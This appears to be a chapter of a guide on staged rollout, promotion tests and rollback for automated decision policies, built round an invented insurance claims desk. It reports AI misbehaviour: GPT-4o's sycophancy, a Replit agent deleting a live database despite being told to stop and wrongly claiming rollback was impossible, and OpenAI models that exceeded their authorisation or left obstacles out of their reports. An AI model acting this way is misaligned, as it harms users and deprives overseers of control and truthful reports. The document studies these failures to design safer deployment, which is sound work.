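Researchers can add some of the missing situations to a recorded test. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) generate images from positions near the human driver's route before the test begins. The model also plans from these positions, and its score gives the most weight to those closest to where its first plan would have taken the car. Across 83 planners, this score explained 80% of the variation in scores in interactive simulation, compared with 70% for the best earlier recorded method. NAVSIM's second version uses this approach. The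 four models that Gao and colleagues tested with it scored 88.6 to 91.7 out of 100, but completed only 9% to 68% of turns in the interactive simulators.

In a full simulator, a model's actions affect the situations it faces next, which can also help to train it. Gao and colleagues took a lane-keeping model and trained it first on recorded drives, then on situations it reached while driving in a simulator. Its success rate on turns rose from 19% to 51% after the first stage and 76% after the second. In two simulators not used for training, the rate rose from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%.

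Simulators can also be inaccurate, though. In *RECAST* (2026), the same planner avoided collisions in 22% or 63% of runs, depending on how the software drew the other cars. One of Gao and colleagues' models completed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one interactive test, which seems sensible because each can miss faults the other finds.

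An insurer's simulator would need simulated claimants, whose replies would depend on the insurer's guesses about real claimants. A small live trial replaces some of those guesses with evidence. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality*, a team first checked its model on new surgical patients, then showed its predictions to clinicians in a small share of cases and recorded what the clinicians did.

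A live trial also needs a comparison group to show whether a policy improves outcomes. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cites CONCERN, a randomised trial of a system that warns staff when patients are getting worse. In preliminary results, deaths fell by 35.6% and time in hospital by 11.2%. A silent trial couldn't have measured either effect, because nobody would have acted on the warnings.

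The claims desk can start with much less risk by letting the candidate send its next 150 receipt requests on small claims. At £5 each, the requests will cost £750, and the desk will find out how claimants reply.

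## How should a new policy be given authority in stages?

A wrong £2,000 payment or a wrong refusal does much more harm than an unnecessary receipt request. The insurer therefore needs a plan for when the candidate policy may also pay or refuse claims, and how many claims it may handle this way.

### Limiting the share of cases or the kind of action

The more familiar limit is on the share of cases the candidate decides, which might rise from 1% of claims to 10% and then half, while the incumbent decides the rest. As with the random receipt requests, the desk's code should choose the claims. It should also assign whole households, so that two claims from one address go to the same policy. One way is to turn a hash of the address into a number between 0 and 1. The candidate first handles households below 0.01 and later those below 0.10, so the original 1% stay with the candidate as its share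 grows.

Companies sometimes start with a chosen group instead. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the model to businesses, to give them time to fix security weaknesses. This can protect people, but businesses' experience may be a poor guide to how everyone else will use the model.

Limiting the share makes a disaster less likely but no smaller. Suppose the candidate loses a decimal point and pays £90,000 for a £900 camera. With 1% of the desk's 200 claims a day, it handles only two claims a day, but one is enough. If the payment tool rejects anything above £200, the candidate can't make this mistake at any share. Where a single action can do great harm, the limit on actions should therefore come first. Here is an illustrative plan for the desk:

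| Stage | What the candidate may do alone | Share of claims | Worst result of one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for a receipt | 10%, then all | £5 and an annoyed customer |
| 2 | Also pay claims under £200 | 10%, 50%, then all | £200 |
| 3 | Also pay claims up to £2,000 | 10%, 50%, then all | £2,000 |
| Never | Refuse a claim | None, because a person approves every refusal | |

Jarmak recommends the same structure for coding agents. Authority grows one step at a time within a class of action, evidence from one class doesn't carry over to another, and a minimum requirement for human approval is permanent. So 3,000 sensible receipt requests are not evidence for letting the candidate make payments.

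OpenAI combined the two kinds of limit for Astra. Before the release, it announced that the model would be available soon, but that at first only a group of testers would be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

### A promotion rule

At the end of each stage, somebody has to decide whether the candidate moves up. People who have spent months building it will be tempted to excuse a disappointing result, so the insurer needs a rule fixed in advance, like the deployment test in *ECHO*. As a formula, that test is:

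Promote(p) = 1[ΔQ ≥ δ] · 1[ΔH ≤ 0] · 1[C(p) ≤ C_max]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. ΔQ is the gain in quality, δ the required margin, ΔH the change in risk, and C(p) the candidate's cost. The formula multiplies the three brackets, so a single failed condition makes the result 0. A candidate that saves a lot of money but slightly raises the risk doesn't pass, though it might if the insurer added quality, risk and cost into one score.

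The weak point is the condition ΔH ≤ 0, because the desk can only estimate the risk. Suppose the incumbent makes 20 wrong payments in 3,000 claims and the candidate makes 18 in another 3,000. The candidate passes, but the 95% range for the difference runs from about 14 fewer wrong payments to 10 more. If the two policies were equally risky, the candidate would pass about half the time. The desk needs to state how much extra risk it would tolerate and require enough claims to rule out a larger increase.

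### How many clean claims are enough?

Suppose the insurer wants to rule out more than one wrong payment per 1,000 claims. The 95% upper limit used earlier for the offline grader applies here too. It is the rate p at which the chance of n clean claims, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%, and for large n it has a simple approximation:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 clean claims. A large insurer with 20,000 claims a day could collect them in 15 days by giving the candidate 1% of its claims. The invented desk, with 200 claims a day, would need 1,500 days at 1%, or 15 days if the candidate decided every claim. A plan that lists only percentages can therefore be very slow at a small firm and too risky at a large one.

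Smaller stages can rule out the worst candidate policies first. Just 300 clean claims would rule out an error rate above one in 100, and the desk could require these before exposing thousands of claims to a new policy.

A claim counts as clean only if somebody has checked it. If the insurer's investigators find half of all wrong payments, 3,000 apparently clean claims rule out only wrong-payment rates above two in 1,000. The formula also treats claims as independent. Three thousand claims from one quiet month provide little evidence about the error rate in the week after a storm, when hundreds of similar claims arrive together.

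Good candidates can fail the test too. One that makes a wrong payment once in 10,000 claims has a 26% chance of making at least one in 3,000. If the desk instead uses a test of 4,750 claims that allows one wrong payment, it gets the same protection against bad candidates, and this good candidate passes 92% of the time. But the desk has to choose between the two tests before testing starts.

### Checking the results every day

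Managers look at the numbers every morning and want to act on them, which can invalidate the calculation. Suppose the desk restarts its count after each wrong payment and promotes the candidate as soon as it has 3,000 clean claims in a row. A candidate with a true error rate of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing within the first 3,000 claims. The chance rises to 20% by 6,000 claims and 44% by 12,000, and if the desk keeps waiting, the candidate is certain to pass eventually.

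A sequential test allows for repeated looks. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a well-known one in the 1940s, which compares how well two rates explain the results so far. For the claims desk, these could be an unacceptable rate of one in 1,000 and a good rate of one in 10,000. After n claims with k wrong payments, the ratio is:

Λ = 0.1ᵏ × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each clean claim raises Λ by about 0.09%, and each wrong payment divides it by ten. The desk promotes the candidate when Λ reaches 20. If the true rate of wrong payments is one in 1,000 or higher, the chance that Λ ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, no matter how often the desk checks it.

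| Wrong payments | Clean claims needed with one look, planned in advance | Clean claims needed when looking after every claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,330 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 5,880 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 8,440 |

With no wrong payments, being able to check the results at any time requires only about 11% more claims. The desk can also use the same ratio to withdraw the candidate, for example when Λ falls to 1/20. Two wrong payments in roughly the first 1,800 claims are enough to reach that threshold. If the candidate is good, the chance that Λ ever falls that low is at most 5%.

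### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turn the promotion rule into a guarantee. The user chooses a minimum acceptable performance ρ and an acceptable risk of error δ (which isn't the δ in the *ECHO* formula). The method may return a new policy only if:

Pr(V(π_new) < ρ) ≤ δ

Here V is the policy's true average performance. The method uses old records, weighted by propensity as in off-policy evaluation, and works as follows:

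1. Split the records into two parts.
2. Use the first part to search for a policy that looks likely to pass.
3. Use only the second part to calculate a lower limit on that policy's performance, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. If the limit is at least ρ, return the new policy. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the incumbent stays.

The split matters because the search picks the policy that looks best on the first part, and some of that policy's apparent advantage will be due to luck.

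Suppose the desk has 10,000 records in which the incumbent chose each relevant action with probability at least 0.2, so no weighted outcome exceeds 5. The simplest lower limit, from Hoeffding's inequality, subtracts this margin from the estimate when δ is 0.05:

5 × √(ln 20 / 20,000) = 0.061

If the candidate settles an estimated 95% of claims correctly, the limit is 88.9%. With ρ set at the incumbent's 90%, the desk keeps the incumbent, even though the candidate is probably better. If the incumbent had chosen some of those actions only 1% of the time, the margin would be 1.22, and no candidate could pass.

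Thomas and colleagues use tighter limits than this one, though two of their three methods give only approximate guarantees. The guarantee also applies to one promotion at a time, so ten promotions at 5% risk each could carry up to a 50% chance of at least one mistake. And it assumes that future cases resemble the old ones. The method is therefore better for choosing which policy enters the first live stage than for replacing the stages.

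### A live test that rewarded flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update got through three kinds of test.

| Test | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|
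| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including on behaviour | No deployment test measured sycophancy |
| Live comparison with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model | The measures couldn't distinguish helping people from pleasing them |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style |

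The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the ratings had probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

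The live comparison also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so the company was grading the model partly on the signal that had helped cause the fault. A larger comparison would have measured people's liking for the flattery more precisely, but it wouldn't have fixed this problem.

OpenAI released the new version because its numbers were good, although a few experts were uneasy about it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

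OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. One percent of that is 5 million people, probably enough to produce the complaints that OpenAI noticed over the weekend. Limiting the update to 1% of users for a week might therefore have spared nearly everyone else, but only if somebody had read the complaints as well as the ratings.

OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems of behaviour, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the live comparison looks good. An impression has no threshold, but this promise is compatible with fixing the promotion rule in advance if judgement can only delay a promotion. An expert could stop the candidate until somebody has built a test for a suspected fault, but couldn't waive a failed test.

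### CrowdStrike's hand-written rules

Policies written by hand can also fail in this way. CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors Windows computers for signs of an attack. Some of its detection relies on machine learning, but its engineers also write matching rules by hand and send them out as data files. These files change what the software looks for without changing the program.

In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of rule, for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition gave each rule 21 fields to match, but the program supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch survived:

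- The 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value.
- A stress test used a rule that matched any possible value.
- The program that checks new rules before release assumed that all 21 values would be there.
- The first rules sent to customers also had a wildcard in the last field.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that those first rules performed as expected in production. But their performance was no evidence that a rule using the last field would work, just as the Python solutions in the coding study couldn't test a grader that had changed only for Go.

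On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which had a real condition in field 21. The program tried to read a value beyond the end of its list. Because this part of the software runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops. By 29 July, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again.

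CrowdStrike had not released the rules in stages. Even a tiny first stage would probably have prevented most of the damage, because the crash came the next time Windows sent the software a relevant notification. If nine machines in ten fail soon after an update, a trial on ten will almost certainly reveal the fault. Larger samples, such as the 3,000 clean cases, matter for faults that appear occasionally.

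CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small "canary" group of computers first, and then to successively larger groups. After each increase, it waits and collects data on crashes, slow performance and surges of false alarms, and it withdraws the rule if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose when and where they receive updates. CrowdStrike also fixed the original fault and now tests every field of every rule type with something other than a wildcard.

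### A model that OpenAI held back

A gate is only useful if it sometimes stops a release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within the scope of what people had asked and authorised it to do, or at telling them what work it had done.

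Both failings would also weaken a staged rollout. A model that exceeds its authorisation may ignore a limit set only in its instructions, so the claims desk should put the £200 limit in the payment tool, where the candidate can't override it. A model that misreports its work spoils the evidence for the next promotion if anybody relies on its reports. If the candidate writes "receipt checked" when it hasn't checked, the desk will count an unchecked claim as clean. The desk should therefore use the tools' records to count clean claims.

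OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes expanding access to a model in stages. The model starts in an isolated research environment, moves to practical work by OpenAI's employees, and then goes to outside users. It needs a safety review before each move. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

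The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. GPT-6 Astra is the earlier released model, so GPT-6.2 may still report more honestly than the version OpenAI held back. But the finding shows that a new version can pass the gate and still be worse than its predecessor at something closely related to the reason for the delay.

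### What the stages can miss

Some harms take longer to appear than the stage lasts. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on GPT-4o, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. One flattering reply is pleasant, but weeks of them may do damage. At the claims desk, a 15-day stage ends long before the fraud investigations do. The insurer can leave 5% of households with the incumbent for a year after the rollout, so that the desk can compare the candidate's wrong payments with the incumbent's over the same months.

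Ruling out rare harms takes more cases than most organisations have. To rule out a disaster rate above one in 100,000 claims, the desk would need 300,000 clean claims, which is 1,500 days of all its work and more than any realistic stage can supply. Limiting the kinds of action the policy can take is a better defence because it doesn't depend on anyone having seen the disaster first.

Other effects appear only at full scale. Suppose the incumbent sends 12 claims a day to people, the candidate would send 24, and the staff can handle 20. With the candidate on a tenth of claims, the staff receive about 13 a day, and with half, 18. They can keep up until the last stage, when a backlog starts to grow by four claims a day. The desk can predict this backlog in the early stages by scaling up the number of claims the candidate sends to people. Claimants' behaviour is much harder to predict. While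 only 1% of small claims go through unchecked, hardly anyone will notice, so fraudsters have little reason to change their behaviour until the rollout is complete.

No stage will catch a fault that improves the measures used to judge the policy, as happened with GPT-4o. If the desk judged the candidate by speed and customer satisfaction, a policy that paid every claim immediately would win, and testing it on more claims would only make that result more certain. The desk needs at least one measure that gets worse when the candidate gives people what they want but shouldn't have, such as the share of randomly audited payments that prove to be wrong.

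### The cost of waiting

Delaying a better candidate keeps the worse policy in charge. In the four-week shadow run, the incumbent requested 1,400 receipts and the candidate would have requested 600. Each receipt costs the desk £5, so delay costs about £200 per working day, or £4,000 for an extra month of testing (20 working days). Suppose the fault the insurer fears is one wrong £300 payment in every 100 claims, which nobody would notice for six months. That would cost £600 a day, or £72,000 over 120 working days. The extra month is then worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-18 chance of catching such a fault.

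Delay can do much more harm in other settings. Preliminary results for CONCERN, the hospital warning system, suggest that each month of delay could lead to preventable deaths. CrowdStrike also had a reason to hurry, because it designed these updates to respond quickly to new attacks, and a customer without the latest rule may be exposed. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases.

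The best way to reduce this delay is to set the length of each stage by how long the fault it is meant to catch takes to appear. A crash shows up within minutes, so a security company can send a rule to a few hundred computers, wait an hour, and still send it to everyone else the same day. The claims desk can finish the receipt stage in a few weeks, because claimants reply within days. The stage for larger payments should last longer, since an investigation may take months to show that a payment was wrong.

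## What can be undone after a policy has acted?

When an investigation shows that the candidate has been paying false claims, the insurer can switch back to the incumbent within a minute. This prevents further wrong payments but recovers none of the money already paid. Suppose an engineer installs a faulty version at 10:00, it makes ten wrong payments an hour, each of £150, and somebody notices at 14:00. The insurer then has three separate problems to fix.

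| What needs reversing | State of the claims desk at 14:00 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The policy version | The faulty version is still deciding claims | A minute, if the insurer kept the old version |
| Effects in the world | 40 people have £6,000 that the insurer didn't owe them | Weeks, and some of the money won't come back |
| What later versions learn from the period | 40 records show payments that drew no complaints | As long as it takes to find and correct the records |

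A rollback changes only the policy version, and even that can go wrong.

### Knight Capital's rollback

In August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital tried to stop a fault by removing new software, which made the fault worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and explained what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003, but left its code on the servers. Power Peg used a count of the shares traded so far to stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

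In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. From 27 July Knight installed the code on a few of the eight servers at a time, but a technician missed one. Installing it in stages gave little protection, because orders wouldn't use the flag until the programme started.

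On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders. The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

While the router was still trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The old code on those servers still contained Power Peg, and it had been harmless only as long as nobody used the flag. Restoring it did not remove the flag from incoming orders, so all eight servers now had the fault.

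The claims desk could make a similar mistake. Suppose the candidate has requested receipts for 150 small claims, and the replies haven't arrived when the insurer restores the incumbent. The incumbent pays every claim under £200 immediately, so it might pay all 150. Before the rollout, the insurer should decide which version will finish open cases. It should also test the rollback on a copy of the desk that contains open cases, rather than only checking that the old program starts.

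Stopping a policy can be safer than reverting to an earlier version. The SEC found that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The desk's equivalent is a switch that sends every claim to a person until somebody has found the cause of the malfunction. Knight also had a chance to stop before the market opened, when its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

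### Saved copies and holding periods

A snapshot is a saved copy of the state before an action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring that state exactly. The copy must be complete, whoever acted must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A wrong payment fails the second condition even if the insurer's log is perfect, because the insurer can't take money out of a claimant's bank account.

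Restoring a snapshot can also destroy later work. Suppose an agent rewrites the desk's table of repair prices on Monday, an employee corrects the boiler price on Tuesday, and the insurer restores Sunday's copy on Wednesday. This removes both the agent's mistake and the employee's correction. Waghmare and Sufi saw this in tests on text files. Merging the versions preserved a later edit in a different paragraph, but overlapping edits needed a separate decision. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added to it later. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so comparing it with the snapshot would not have revealed the lost row.

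A holding period delays an action so that people can still cancel it. If the desk waits two hours before sending each payment, the insurer can cancel the 20 payments, out of 40, that the faulty version approved after 12:00. A five-hour hold would have let it cancel all 40, but any hold also makes every honest claimant wait. A hold works only if people notice the fault before it ends, so it can stop a sudden burst of wrong payments but not a fraud that takes months to discover.

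### Compensating actions

If an action has already taken effect, the insurer may be able to offset it with another. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, developed this idea for databases. Some tasks, such as processing an insurance claim, can take hours or days, and locking the data until they finish would hold up everybody else. Garcia-Molina and Salem divide such a task into steps T₁ to Tₙ, which take effect one at a time, and give each step a compensating action C. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

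T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

So either the task finishes or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Suppose the desk replaces a broken laptop by setting aside £640, ordering a new one and booking a courier. If no courier is available, the desk cancels the order and then releases the £640. Releasing the money first could leave it with an order it can't pay for. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the same principle to agents, using a log of completed actions to compensate for dependent steps before the steps they depend on.

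A compensating action doesn't necessarily restore the old state. To cancel an airline booking, for example, the system subtracts one from the current number of bookings. Writing back the old number would erase any bookings made since. Garcia-Molina and Salem also suggest stopping payment on a cheque and sending a second letter to explain a mistaken first one. They concede that compensation may be impossible if a step fires a missile.

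Compensation can fail too. A compensating action with a bug will probably fail again when the system retries it, so the system can neither finish the task nor back out of it. Garcia-Molina and Salem propose keeping an alternative version of the compensating action, or asking a programmer to step in. A more ordinary problem for the insurer is that some people will have spent the money. If 30 of the 40 return their £150, the insurer recovers £4,500 of its £6,000, minus the cost of asking.

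### A crash between paying and recording the payment

Before the desk can retry or compensate for an action, it has to know whether the action happened. Suppose it is paying £640 on claim 48213:

1. The desk records in its own database that it is about to pay.
2. It sends the payment request to the bank.
3. The bank transfers the money.
4. The desk's server crashes before recording the bank's reply.

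After the restart, the database shows a payment that the desk started but didn't finish. The record would look the same if the server had crashed before sending the request. If the desk tries again, it may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the claimant may get nothing.

The usual remedy is an operation identifier. The desk stores an identifier such as "claim 48213, payment 1" in step 1 and sends it with the request in step 2. After the crash, the desk resends the request with the same identifier. If the bank has already made that payment, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. This works only if the bank checks identifiers. If it doesn't, the desk can search the bank's list of recent payments before retrying, although a payment still in progress may not be listed yet.

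*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks with simulated business services, such as renewing a subscription, and introduced one fault per run. Its recovery rates cover only tasks that the agent completed when there was no fault. When a service carried out a request but its confirmation was lost, agents using two commercial models recovered 21% of the time with plain retries. Adding identifiers raised this to just 33%, because only three of the twelve tasks used services that checked them. When every service checked them, agents recovered 97% of the time and never duplicated an action.

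The timing of the fault also matters. Sah and colleagues compared three points of failure on four of the tasks:

| Method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change, with the confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with identifiers | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

An identifier can prevent a repeated action but can't repair a half-finished one. Checking first helped with only one of the four half-finished tasks, because the agent also needs to see the intermediate state and be able to fix it.

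### When an agent rewrites its request

Ordinary software retries by resending the same request, but an agent may write a new one. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that act by writing short programs in AppWorld's simulated apps. If a program fails on its third line, the first two lines may already have changed something. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6% of such partial failures led to a harmful recovery, with a 95% range of 15.6% to 34.4%. Nearly all the cases they could confirm were in the shopping app.

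Of the 30 harmful recoveries in the sample, 20 repeated an earlier action, four deleted something that should have stayed, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The harm remained at the end of all 30 runs. A monitor that checks only for repeated actions would miss the deletions and new mistakes.

In a pilot with 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov let the model supply the operation identifiers. This produced no detectable benefit, because the model gave repeated actions new identifiers. They also calculated that identifiers derived by software from the content of each request would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but also necessary repeats in 30 runs. At the claims desk, a customer who breaks two £150 phones in different months may be owed two identical payments. The desk's own code should therefore build the identifier from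 the claim number and the decision, which stay the same however the agent words its request.

### How well can agents undo their own mistakes?

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out and had told it to make no more changes. According to the agent's messages, a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. An agent's account is therefore a poor guide to what people can restore.

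Recovery also depends on where the backups are. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which one failure could affect both the live data and the backups. The insurer should therefore keep its backups where the agent has no permission to access them.

Researchers had proposed an undo function for agents before the Replit incident. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. Their software lets an agent act and then lets a person reverse the result. For irreversible actions, they proposed limiting the possible damage, for example by letting an agent read emails but not send them.

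More recent systems differ in when they work out how to reverse an action. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, in which an undo agent keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them if something goes wrong. POLAR itself works out the recovery steps in advance, so a person can inspect them before approving the action. Rollback mechanisms are still rare. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), found one in only 27 of 435 works.

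*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested 12 models on 129 mistakes that agents had made during ordinary tasks. Each model took over immediately after a mistake. To recover completely, it had to correct the mistake, preserve everything else that mattered and finish the task. In some settings it also had to tell the user about the mistake. The best model recovered completely 16% of the time without help and 27% of the time with instructions for the repair.

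Those percentages include mistakes with no known fix. Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 mistakes, proved that 15 were impossible to correct, and couldn't determine whether the remaining 57 were fixable. Twelve of the mistakes with a demonstrated fix were never corrected by any model, even with instructions. Finishing the task also didn't reliably mean that the mistake had been repaired. In 40 of 84 AppWorld runs that passed the task's own test, the original mistake remained, and some of these mistakes were duplicate payments.

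Restoring only the agent's own state is easier, but Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that this would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model classified the failures, so the counts are approximate.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, but keeps a memory of earlier attempts so the agent doesn't repeat them. That memory can become false. If a claims agent returns to a point before it checked a receipt but still remembers "receipt checked", it may skip the check. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore separates facts that belong to the abandoned attempt from lessons that remain useful.

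### Estimating whether an action is reversible

A policy could avoid some of these problems by predicting which actions it can reverse. Some reinforcement-learning programs estimate this from experience. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a method that compares the likelihood of a change with that of the opposite change. If a vase often goes from whole to broken but never from broken to whole, breaking it is probably irreversible. The method in *Learning to Undo* (2025) instead keeps a running estimate, based on recent experience, of how reversible each action is in each situation, and combines it with a rollback function.

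*When to Ask for Help* also presents a program that requests a reset when it estimates that it is stuck. This works for a robot that a person can lift out of a corner, but a reset would come too late for a claims system that has already sent the money.

These methods become less reliable as mistakes become harder to undo, which is when mistakes matter most. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested several of them, including the one from *Learning to Undo*, on tasks that it made progressively less reversible. Every method that had to recover by itself got stuck more often as reversibility fell. None got stuck on matching tasks with the same layout but no irreversible states. A program that learns from its own mistakes also has to take some irreversible actions before it can recognize them.

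People can write the list instead. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes and put 115 of them in the least reversible class. Unlisted tools go in that class by default. But people disagree about where a tool belongs. When Sufi reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI system, 75 of 148 ratings matched the list and 67 were stricter. Some of the differences arose over whether to count the possibility that outsiders had seen the change. The insurer should therefore record both the label and why it considers an action reversible.

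### What nobody can take back

If the desk emails a claimant's medical history to the wrong person, deleting the message doesn't make that person forget what they read. If a wrong refusal leaves a family without heating for two weeks in January, a later payment covers the boiler but doesn't undo the weeks of cold or any illness they caused. The insurer has to prevent such harm by requiring a person's approval before the decision policy acts or by limiting what the policy can do.

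Policies need limits on total activity as well as on single actions, because a £200 limit on each payment would still allow 1,000 wrong payments of £199. If the desk normally pays £25,000 a day, its payment tool could also stop and alert somebody when the day's payments reach £40,000. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected its unwanted trades, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop new orders. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't show the limits. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short.

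Gathering information can be irreversible too. If the desk asks an employer whether a claimant's laptop was stolen at work, the employer learns about the claim. Even opening a web page can disclose private data if the requested address contains it. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that requires approval for such requests after an agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

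They applied the rule to recorded runs and compared it with a simpler one based on whether a tool reads or writes. The new rule would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify that action, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. All 11 extra cases depended on treating web reads as possible disclosures. The new rule added only nine approval requests across 1,209 ordinary runs, but both rules required approval about 1.6 times per run, which may be often enough for people to start approving requests without reading them.

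### What later versions learn from a bad period

The 40 wrong payments look like successes in the insurer's records until somebody corrects them. If the insurer trains its next model on these records, the model may learn to make the same payments even without the original bug. Each decision record includes the policy version, so the insurer can find the affected records and correct them or leave them out of training. It should also check for notes that the faulty version left in claimants' files, such as "low risk", because the restored version may read them.

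*Always-On Agents* recommends linking every external effect to the records that justified it. If the desk's search tool returned outdated insurance terms for a week, the insurer could use these links to list every payment and refusal that relied on those terms. Without the links, staff would have to investigate every claim from that week.

### Should the insurer reopen old decisions?

A better version of a policy can also cast doubt on past decisions that nobody had questioned. tianpan.co's *The Agent Backfill Problem*, a guide for software teams, distinguishes between scoring a new model on a sample of old cases, listing what it would have decided in every case, and letting it act on the differences. The first two change nothing for customers, but with the third, a claimant could receive a second payment or an apology for something they have forgotten.

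Suppose employees approved 3,000 refusals that the candidate recommended last year, and a new version would have paid 120 of those claims. The new version could be wrong, or a claim could have been so borderline that either version might have paid or refused it. Employees should therefore review the 120 using the evidence available and the insurance terms in force at the time. They should also review a random 120 of the 2,880 claims that both versions would refuse, because both may have the same fault.

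Say they find 90 wrong refusals in the first group and three in the random sample of 120. That rate suggests about 72 wrong refusals among the 2,880, so reopening only the disagreements would miss nearly half of all wrong refusals. The estimate is rough, with a 95% range of about 15 to 200, but it is high enough to justify a larger sample.

The insurer can treat errors differently. tianpan.co suggests requiring a review of high-impact decisions that people have a right to contest, making it optional for minor or reversible ones, and forbidding the insurer from repeating an action where that would cause new harm. I think the insurer should correct wrong refusals even when the claimants haven't complained, since many won't know the desk made a mistake. Asking honest claimants to return £150 a year later is harder to justify, because they may have spent it in good faith.

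Somebody needs the authority to make these choices, and tianpan.co recommends naming that person before the new version goes live. Otherwise the list of 120 disputed refusals may sit on a dashboard until somebody outside the company asks about it.

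## Are hand-written rules easier to audit than learned ones?

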